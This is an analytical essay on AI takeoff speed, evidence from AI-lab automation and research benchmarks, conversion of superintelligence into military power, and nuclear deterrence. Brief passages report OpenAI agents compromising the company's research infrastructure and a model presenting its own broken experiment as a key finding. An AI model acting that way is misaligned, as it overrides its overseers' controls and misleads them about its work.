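
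The interval also depends on the starting pace. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, every time in the table would fall by three quarters, and even an *r* of 0.8 would give a thousandfold gain in about two years. So an *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a short interval. Software gains also have a limit, since a chip can do only so much useful work however good the program is. If software reached that limit before superintelligence, the rest of the interval would depend on how fast more and better chips could be made.

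### Chips for experiments

Aschenbrenner allowed for a shortage of chips for experiments by assuming that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. If useful research grows as the number of researchers raised to a power *a*, this assumption makes *a* equal to one sixth. Progress then accelerates only if *ar* > 1, so *r* would have to be greater than 6.

He applies the discount only once, to the first jump in the number of researchers. If chips kept limiting research to the same degree, the feedback he relies on would fade. But this calculation overstates the problem, because estimates of *r* come from years when researchers were already competing for chips, so they include some of the discount.

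Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out the sceptical view that takeoff could take decades, because limited chips slow AI research while factory construction and regulation slow the automation of the economy that makes the chips. The post also gives the reply from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own research. According to that reply, smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster would therefore make overall AI progress about five times faster, even with no new chips.

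*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms add a factor of three a year, and improvements made after training, such as better use of tools, add roughly another three. Software therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve 1.7 times as fast to keep AI progress at its present pace.

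The reply assumes that researchers can make up for missing chips, and the evidence on this conflicts. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, laboratories could replace chips with researchers fairly easily. When they accounted for experiments on leading models needing more computing power as the models grow, extra researchers without extra chips added almost nothing. Four laboratories are too few to show which result is right.

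### The published estimates

The chances quoted earlier of a takeoff shorter than three years come from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which is now mostly of historical interest. The model combined growing spending on chips with the gradual automation of tasks, and Davidson built it before AI could do much research.

He and Tom Houlden took a narrower question in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ask how far software improvements alone could advance AI once it can do all AI research. They use values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, and assume that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster when the automated researchers start work. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

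The length of the interval depends partly on how far superintelligence is beyond human-level AI. If the gap is ten years of ordinary progress, the chance of an interval shorter than a year is roughly 20 percent. If the gap is three years, the chance is about 60 percent. New chips arriving during that year would raise both figures.

In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated *r* from the history of software in fields such as image recognition. Most of their estimates were near or above 1. They found a value of about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, which has unusually good records of the effort behind it. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but the higher estimates rest on rougher measures of effort.

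The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI would be speeding up research by then. The speed-up starts at fivefold with a "superhuman coder" and reaches 250-fold with an AI researcher far better than any human. The median estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year, with wide uncertainty. The Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the group behind the forecast later moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The new dates suggest an interval of two to four years, though the gap between two central dates need not equal the typical interval.

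| Estimate | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI that can do all of them | About a 50% chance of under 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI that does all AI research | Three years' worth of further progress | About a 60% chance of under 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI that does all AI research | Ten years' worth of further progress | About a 20% chance of under 1 year |
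| *AI 2027*, original forecast | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| *AI 2027* authors, revised dates | Autonomous coding | Superintelligence | Roughly 2 to 4 years |

None of these starts with full human-level AI. The *AI 2027* figures count from autonomous coding, so if the rest of the scenario is right, they are better read as upper limits on *G* than as estimates of it.

### OpenAI's records

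According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their code and documents by hand until 2023, and by 2026 AI agents were writing entire files. Agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research agents now do.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) estimated that agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

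OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether the agents succeeded at each task and estimate how long a person would have taken. From January to July, the success rate rose for most task lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention.

The next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers might have changed which tasks they assigned, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers learned what agents do well and assigned more of those tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better. If they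 assigned harder tasks instead, the figures would understate the progress.

The success rate also varied greatly by kind of work. It was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Uneven automation limits the overall speed-up because people still have to do the remaining work. If AI did half of a project instantly, the project would go twice as fast at most. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over work that fills 90 percent of the project's time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

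A survey in the November report gives a rough idea of the present speed-up. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.4. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and a gain in staff productivity may not speed up research by the same amount. Still, both figures are close to the early speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in Aschenbrenner's slower scenario.

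OpenAI's figures are better evidence of when the interval will start than of how long it will last. Even if agents succeed at nearly every eight-hour task by 2028, *r* could still turn out to be 0.8. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's stock of chips had also grown a lot, so the record is not clear evidence of faster research.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

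If chips are the limit, an AI that learns more from each experiment matters more than one that writes code faster. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models learn from experiments, using eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill did not affect the results. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

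Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43 percent of the computing to reach the same score. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. The efficiency multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months (range 1.7 to 5 months).

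If efficiency kept doubling every three months, models would be about 37 times as efficient as the best human attempts within a year. At the earlier pace, they would be about four times as efficient. In the first case, much of the compute objection to a fast takeoff would disappear. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured final scores instead, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both results can be right, because extra experiments bring little improvement late in a project, so a slightly better score can be equivalent to a lot of extra computing.

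TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so the model never has to decide what is worth studying. Forty chip-hours is tiny compared with the experiments that take up leading laboratories' computing power, and skill at small experiments might not carry over to large ones.

Models do worse on other tests, which cover that earlier decision. For one of these, Anthropic asked experienced researchers to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by one of its models. Other researchers agreed with these choices 77 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

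Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than its judges would lose marks. This is a weakness in a test meant to detect superhuman research, but probably a small one while models struggle with ordinary proposals.

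### A test on ordinary office work

Epoch AI tried to automate its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. None of the work would have been accepted from an employee without revision.

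GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who checked the set-up would have caught the mistake, but in a fully automated laboratory the next experiment might have built on it.

In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system meant to judge and improve its own research.

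The result is good evidence that human-level AI had not arrived by November 2026, since a skilled person can do these jobs. It is weak evidence about *G*. Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered, as it did with basic chart-making, so the lack of passes partly reflects which tasks remain. A system that failed every task at 95 percent might also pass them all a few months later without showing how fast it would improve after that.

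Epoch AI's index does not yet show a clear acceleration. Leading models have gained a steady 14 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and two years at that pace gives 165. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166. A point on the index does not represent a fixed gain in ability, so steady gains in score could hide rapid growth in what the systems can do. But if AI systems were already strongly accelerating their own development, scores should have started to rise faster, at least once the laboratories released the resulting models.

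### Laboratories can slow themselves down

The takeoff models assume that laboratories run at full speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

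In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure systems, and the models' use of computing power fell by a further 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. Restrictions on one kind of model may therefore lengthen the interval less than they seem to, unless they also cover how the freed chips are used.

### Uneven abilities

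All these estimates need a start date for the interval, which is hard to set because AI is unlikely to reach human level in everything at once. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a "jagged frontier", in which models excel in fields with plentiful, tidy data, such as coding and formal mathematics, but struggle with work that requires experience or common sense, or that involves badly defined problems. Even the strongest models have different strengths. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's mathematics index but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

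Suppose AI passes the best programmers in 2027, matches the judgement of good researchers in 2029 and can plan a supply convoy as well as a staff officer in 2031. By the strict definition, human-level AI arrives only in 2031. By then, AI research may have been accelerating for years, so superintelligence could follow within months, making *G* very short. Counted from 2027, the same takeoff would last more than four years.

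Armed forces would have had those four years to work with AI that was excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A short *G* therefore doesn't always leave them with little time to adapt, and a forecaster who uses the strict definition should start the integration lag before the interval begins. The end of the interval is just as unclear. A system might design better sensors and break into networks far better than any human team while remaining a mediocre negotiator. It would fall short of superintelligence, but that would matter little to a rival's military.

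### Sceptics on data

Data may limit progress as well as chips. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, and it can learn to write software by checking whether its code passes tests. Skills such as running a five-year research programme offer far fewer examples, and each one takes years to finish. If superintelligence requires being much better than people at such work, the interval might be longer even in a laboratory with plenty of chips. But AI may learn long tasks from many short ones, as people partly do. The rise in OpenAI's figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks gives this some support, though those tasks are far shorter than five years.

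Negele and colleagues looked for limits in computing power, data and algorithms that would make human-level AI implausible in the near term. They judged that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Their study covers only progress up to human-level AI, so the same limits could still slow progress after that.

### What experts expect

Few surveys ask about the interval. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within thirty years of matching them. That answer allows for an interval of decades, but it predates ChatGPT, and a 2022 view of how AI would perform as a researcher deserves little weight now.

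More recent forecasts give dates for superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One in November that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, as Epoch's tests indicate, superintelligence in 2027 would mean an interval of about a year or less. But 2027 is the earliest date these experts think possible, so it is weak evidence of the interval they find most likely.

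The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects superintelligence much later than the leaders of AI companies do, according to Gizmodo. The panel's forecast is a useful check on those leaders, who have products to sell, but a later date is compatible with an interval of any length.

Forecasters can also go wrong by taking the two dates from different people. Someone who combined the earliest date in Defense One's report with the middle of Negele and colleagues' range would conclude that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, before human-level AI in 2035. The difference between the dates is evidence about *G* only if both come from the same forecaster, using the same definitions.

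## Evidence on how long superintelligence takes to become military power

A forecaster who knew exactly when superintelligence would arrive would still need the conversion time, *W*, to date a shift in the military balance. The earlier examples use an assumed value of three years. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system develop a weapon, so the best evidence is how long it now takes to develop weapons and build factories, and what happened when only one country had the atomic bomb.

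### What intelligence can shorten

A superintelligent system might take a few days to design an interceptor missile cheap enough to fire at small drones. Its owner would still have to build the missile, prove that it works and get it to the front in large numbers.

| Step | What more intelligence could shorten | What sets the minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Almost all of it | Missing data about materials and the enemy |
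| Physical experiments | The number of experiments | How long each one takes |
| Testing | Analysis between trials, and faults that a simulation can catch | Prototypes, test ranges and the enemy's real countermeasures |
| Tooling | Factory layout and the programming of machines | Construction, and delivery of the machines |
| Mass production | Waste, faults and idle time | Materials, energy and the number of machines |
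| Deployment | Planning and scheduling | Ships, aircraft and bases |
| Training | Nearly all of it for autonomous units, which can run copies of the same software | Practice time for human crews |

A better scientist needs fewer experiments. In the TasteVal study of AI research, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing that the best human attempts used. But a rocket motor takes the same time to cure and burn whoever designed it. A laboratory with enough prototypes can run many tests at once, unless each test depends on the result of the one before.

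As a hypothetical example, suppose an interceptor normally takes two years to design, two to test, one to tool up for and two to build in quantity, or seven years in all. If superintelligence made design almost instant and halved the testing time, the total would fall to four years. Tooling up during the tests could save another year. Armed forces already do this, but a fault found late can mean rebuilding the production line. A system that predicted test results well would reduce that risk.

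The quickest way to better weapons may be new software for machines that a state already owns. If a superintelligent system wrote a much better autopilot for existing drones, their owner could skip tooling and production and would need only to test and install it. The time needed to turn superintelligence into military power therefore varies by capability, and the time that matters for a forecast is that of the quickest capability large enough to shift the balance.

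### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks need almost no production. An attacker has to find a flaw, get into the network, rehearse on a copy of the target and choose a moment. AI is already strong at some of this. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Claude Fable 5 was so good at hacking that the US government temporarily put export controls on it days after its release. A superintelligent system might complete all these steps in weeks, which would make *W* far shorter than three years.

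The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that the results would be decisive. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he points out that no cyber attack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reason to try. He adds that AGI would have no reliable way into systems kept disconnected from outside networks. This protection is imperfect, as the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached them on infected USB drives. But that operation took years to prepare and only delayed the Iranian programme.

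The effects of a cyber attack also fade as the victim repairs its networks. A state that blinded its enemy's air defences for two days would gain little unless it had aircraft ready to attack in that time. The United States and China both have large forces that could do this, so cyber attack is still the best argument that superintelligence could become military power in less than a year.

### The industrial explosion

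For drones, interceptors and submarines, the case for a short conversion time depends on how fast factories can multiply. Normally a country gains little by building factories faster than it can find people to work in them. If AI could do skilled cognitive work and control robots, factories could build robot workers too, and output would compound in what is called an industrial explosion.

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. He finds that with 2017 production methods, the economy would double its output about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years.

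The estimate assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, which makes it cautious in one way, but it also describes an economy that has already been reorganised for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an essay that uses the same method, explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, and robot output grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

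This build-out would begin with human-level AI, before superintelligence exists. If the first doubling of electricity takes four years and takeoff takes six months, three and a half years of work remain when superintelligence arrives. If takeoff takes five years, the doubling is already complete. A slower takeoff would therefore shorten the conversion time for weapons that need a lot of industry, just as it does when conversion depends on integration. Superintelligence might speed up the remaining work, but Binder does not estimate by how much.

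Making weapons would also slow economic growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. After five years it would be 8 times its starting size, compared with 32 times for one that doubled every year. A government expecting war in three years would have to stop building factories much sooner than one expecting it in ten.

Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and calls a few years of delay a rounding error compared with whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for the calendar date, but for a forecaster comparing conversion with an eight-year integration lag, a few years could determine which comes first.

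### Factories and gears

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, starts from existing factories and suppliers. It assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. Its figures are therefore a rough guide to how fast production could grow with money and demand but without superintelligence.

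The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months.

The supply of parts could be the next limit. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If no other industry bought any, world production of the scarcest types could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the number built in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

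Drone production can expand sooner, since Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops. The world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. A superintelligence might design a robot joint that needs no precision reducer, but someone would still have to build a factory to make it.

### From 50,000 drones to four million

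To see what such growth rates mean for *W*, suppose a state acquires 50,000 military drones a year, as the US Army did in mid-2026, and wants to match Ukraine's four million. It needs an 80-fold increase, or about 6.3 doublings.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time to reach four million a year |
|---|---|---|
| World drone output, 2022 to 2025 | 33 months | 17 years |
| Drones after a demand shock, as Denain and Rivière estimate | 10 to 16 months | 5 to 8 years |
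| Binder's fully automated economy | 12 months | 6 years |
| US fighter aircraft in the Second World War | 8 months | 4 years |
| US tanks in the Second World War | 5.6 months | 3 years |

The wartime rates come from the yearly increases that Denain and Rivière list. The United States reached them by converting car factories to military work, so they show what a government can do with an existing industry. If superintelligence let a state expand drone production as fast as the United States expanded tank production, going from superintelligence to military power would take about three years.

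Better design could reduce the number of doublings needed. If each new drone were as effective as eight old ones, the state would need to make only 500,000 a year. That would take 3.3 doublings, saving three years at one doubling a year. Intelligence probably helps most with design, because better designs let the state do more with the factories it has.

Initial production matters just as much. A country making a million suitable drones a year needs two doublings to reach four million. China would probably start much closer to the goal than the United States, because a Chinese firm dominates the market for small drones. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a rival that starts with four times as many factories would offset that lead.

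### Why conversion could take much longer

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up military innovation but concede that existing industrial capacity may limit how fast this happens. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, and robotics keeps advancing slowly, AI may not speed up manufacturing enough to give anyone a decisive advantage, at least in the short term. The argument is weaker if AI learns to control robots as quickly as it learned to write code. Binder expects this, reasoning that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a machine by remote control.

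CNAS argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a country that built AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. It warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes "prove unworkable". A superintelligent system might, for example, design a laser that reliably shoots down drones but costs so much that the defender would do better with nets and guns. CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and it considers AGI, which may be much less inventive than superintelligence, but its point about cost applies to both.

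Even excellent weapons have to work against an enemy who adapts. Weisiger argues that a perfect planner would still lose a good part of the time, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. A child who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors will, on average, lose only a third of the games to a genius. Planning also cannot remove risk, so an AGI might find the best plan available and still fail. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut the German army off if they had understood the plan sooner.

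The comparison with a game assumes that both sides have the same moves. If one state has far better weapons, or ten times as many, each choice achieves something different, so unpredictability protects its enemy much less. Weisiger accepts that AI-directed swarms could overwhelm local defences or make the battlefield almost transparent. But he argues that each advance prompts a counter, as drones in Ukraine prompted jammers and netting, and that heavy losses would leave even the cleverest force limited by how fast it could be resupplied.

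Ukraine and Russia found those counters at a similar, human pace. If only one side had superintelligence, the other might take much longer to find counters, or never find them. This advantage would last only as long as the lead. Weisiger's point about resupply holds up better against this objection, because resupply depends on factories. He also expects AI to strengthen well-supplied defensive positions. If he is right, shifting the balance between great powers would take a larger force than winning a single battle.

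Superintelligence could also shorten some institutional delays. It could draft doctrine and test it in thousands of simulated battles, and autonomous units would not need years of officer training. *Against racing to AGI* argues that there are limits to how fast social processes can go, because lawmakers need time to deliberate and institutions need time to adjust. People would still have to approve funding and decide how much authority to give the machines, and they might reasonably want evidence first, though a frightened government can move quickly, as the United States did with armoured vehicles for Iraq. Superintelligence would probably save more time on paperwork than on winning commanders' trust.

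### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first one, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The US stockpile grew very slowly at first.

| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
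| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The higher series comes from Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of American historical statistics. Each of Gartner's figures is halfway between two successive official ones, so Gartner's are probably year-end estimates, while the official totals seem to be mid-year.

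Much of the delay came before mass production. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, blame scarce materials and laborious methods. After the war, engineers wanted to redesign the Nagasaki bomb to make it easier to produce, but they had no acceptable new high-explosive castings until April 1947. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved a design that gave 75 percent more explosive power from the same amount of nuclear material. The first mass-produced bomb followed in March 1949, three years and eight months after the first American test and five months before the first Soviet test.

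Once production got going, it grew about as fast as wartime tank output. The official total rose from 13 to 170 between 1947 and 1949, doubling roughly every six and a half months. Superintelligence might have removed much of the earlier delay, since a good deal of that delay was design work, but it would have done less about the shortage of materials.

Developing the ability to deliver atomic bombs took longer still. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, had 22 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb. A civilian commission kept the bombs themselves. A war plan drawn up that year called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, with repeat attacks if necessary. Planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, but by June 1948 there were barely 50. For some targets, crews would have had to fly one-way missions.

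Plans grew with the stockpile. By February 1950, the approved plan called for 220 bombs on 104 cities, but official evaluators found that the command could support only a third of the flights required. They also expected the Soviet Union to shoot down half the bombers in a daylight raid, or a third at night. According to Battle, the bomber force became highly capable in 1954, nearly nine years after the first test.

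The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A contributor to an online discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but chose not to use that advantage. The contributor invited correction from better-informed readers. Battle's account makes such an advantage doubtful for most of the monopoly. American planners often had outdated or inaccurate information about their targets and had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so bomber crews might not have found the right laboratories.

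Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical lead, including the hydrogen bomb and smaller warheads, and that the United States could never sustain or take advantage of its superiority.

The case is still a poor guide to superintelligence in several ways, some of which make it look too reassuring. The United States was demobilising, and President Truman was determined to keep the 1950 military budget below $15 billion, so the nine years reflect a peacetime pace rather than the fastest possible one. A government racing for dominance would spend far more. A superintelligent system could also work on every step at once, whereas the bomb could not help design bombers or find Soviet factories. Copying a program takes seconds, far less time than making plutonium.

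Other differences favour the rival. The Soviet Union was rebuilding a ruined country in 1945, while China today is a leading manufacturer and would start with many of the factories needed for a drone war. China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949.

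## Whether nuclear retaliation limits the effect of speed

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state would have to take away its rivals' second-strike capability. This is the hardest part, because a rival needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate.

### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Until 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the country. Nuclear weapons removed that step, as James Fearon explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to outgrow the rest of the world could not safely use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

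Suppose the defender has 600 warheads, which is roughly China's total according to the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. An attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves

600 × 0.05 = 30.

An air force that destroyed 95 percent of an enemy's aircraft would probably have won the air war, but thirty nuclear warheads that survived a similar attack could still destroy thirty cities. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), a written summary of an interview, a surviving 5 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be enough to do vast damage to the United States.

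Raising the success rate to 99 percent still leaves six of the 600 warheads. If each warhead's survival were independent of the others, the attacker would need a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all.

In practice, warheads would not survive or be destroyed independently of one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200, and one mistake in the attack plan could spare many at once. A "95 percent effective" attack could therefore mean that about 30 warheads always survive, or that the attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying every warhead and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is 30 in both cases, but in the second the attacker risks facing the whole arsenal.

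Strategists disagree about how useful it is to destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academic specialists think the ability to destroy 90 percent hardly matters, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes threats more credible. If a government took this view, nuclear deterrence could weaken before any country could disarm a rival completely.

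### The claim that superintelligence could disarm a rival

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would probably give a country enough of an advantage to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But he doesn't estimate how long any of these projects would take or consider what the adversary would do in the meantime.

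Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argues that cost, not physics, has prevented a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side that relies on interceptors runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, by automating design, testing and paperwork. If only one country had such AI, its rival would pay more for each new missile than the leader paid to stop it.

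Pimpale's own figures do not fully support this argument. At two American rocket companies, research and overheads make up about half to two thirds of spending and production makes up the rest, so making research and overheads free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, since some parts cost far more to design and certify than to make. But even a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and his example of a clear advantage, a $100,000 interceptor, would require a hundredfold cut.

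In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. The American lead in released models is about seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months and the project took two years, the rival would match the leader's starting AI with 17 months left. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on a much longer lead, or one that grows as AI speeds up its own development. He thinks one country will probably pull ahead eventually, but he is very uncertain which.

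### Physical limits, countermeasures and the lack of a rehearsal

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. Their first reason is that missile submarines are physically hard to detect, and AI cannot analyse signals that never reach a sensor. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the submarines are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided underwater.

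They also expect defenders to respond, often with simple measures such as decoys and netting, so a country could protect its weapons even if its AI were worse than the attacker's. It might also build more warheads, but this works badly if the attacker keeps improving. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of warheads instead of 95 percent, the defender would need 3,000 warheads instead of 600 to be left with 30. Hiding weapons better is more promising because it reduces the share an attack would destroy.

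An attacker can test individual weapons but cannot rehearse destroying every Chinese launcher and submarine at once. Simulations are only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. A superintelligent system might produce a very accurate plan, but its owner would have no record of similar attacks to check it against. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's statement that it was completely sure where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

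An attacker might be able to prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons by disabling the networks that carry launch orders. Winter-Levy regards cyber attack as the most uncertain part of the problem. Fearon expects the effects of such an attack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system to order retaliation.

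Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare a human speculating about this to a gorilla pondering how humans might defeat it. This is a good reason not to treat today's list of countermeasures as complete. It is a weaker reason to expect a disarming strike, because a government considering one would have the same difficulty judging whether it would work.

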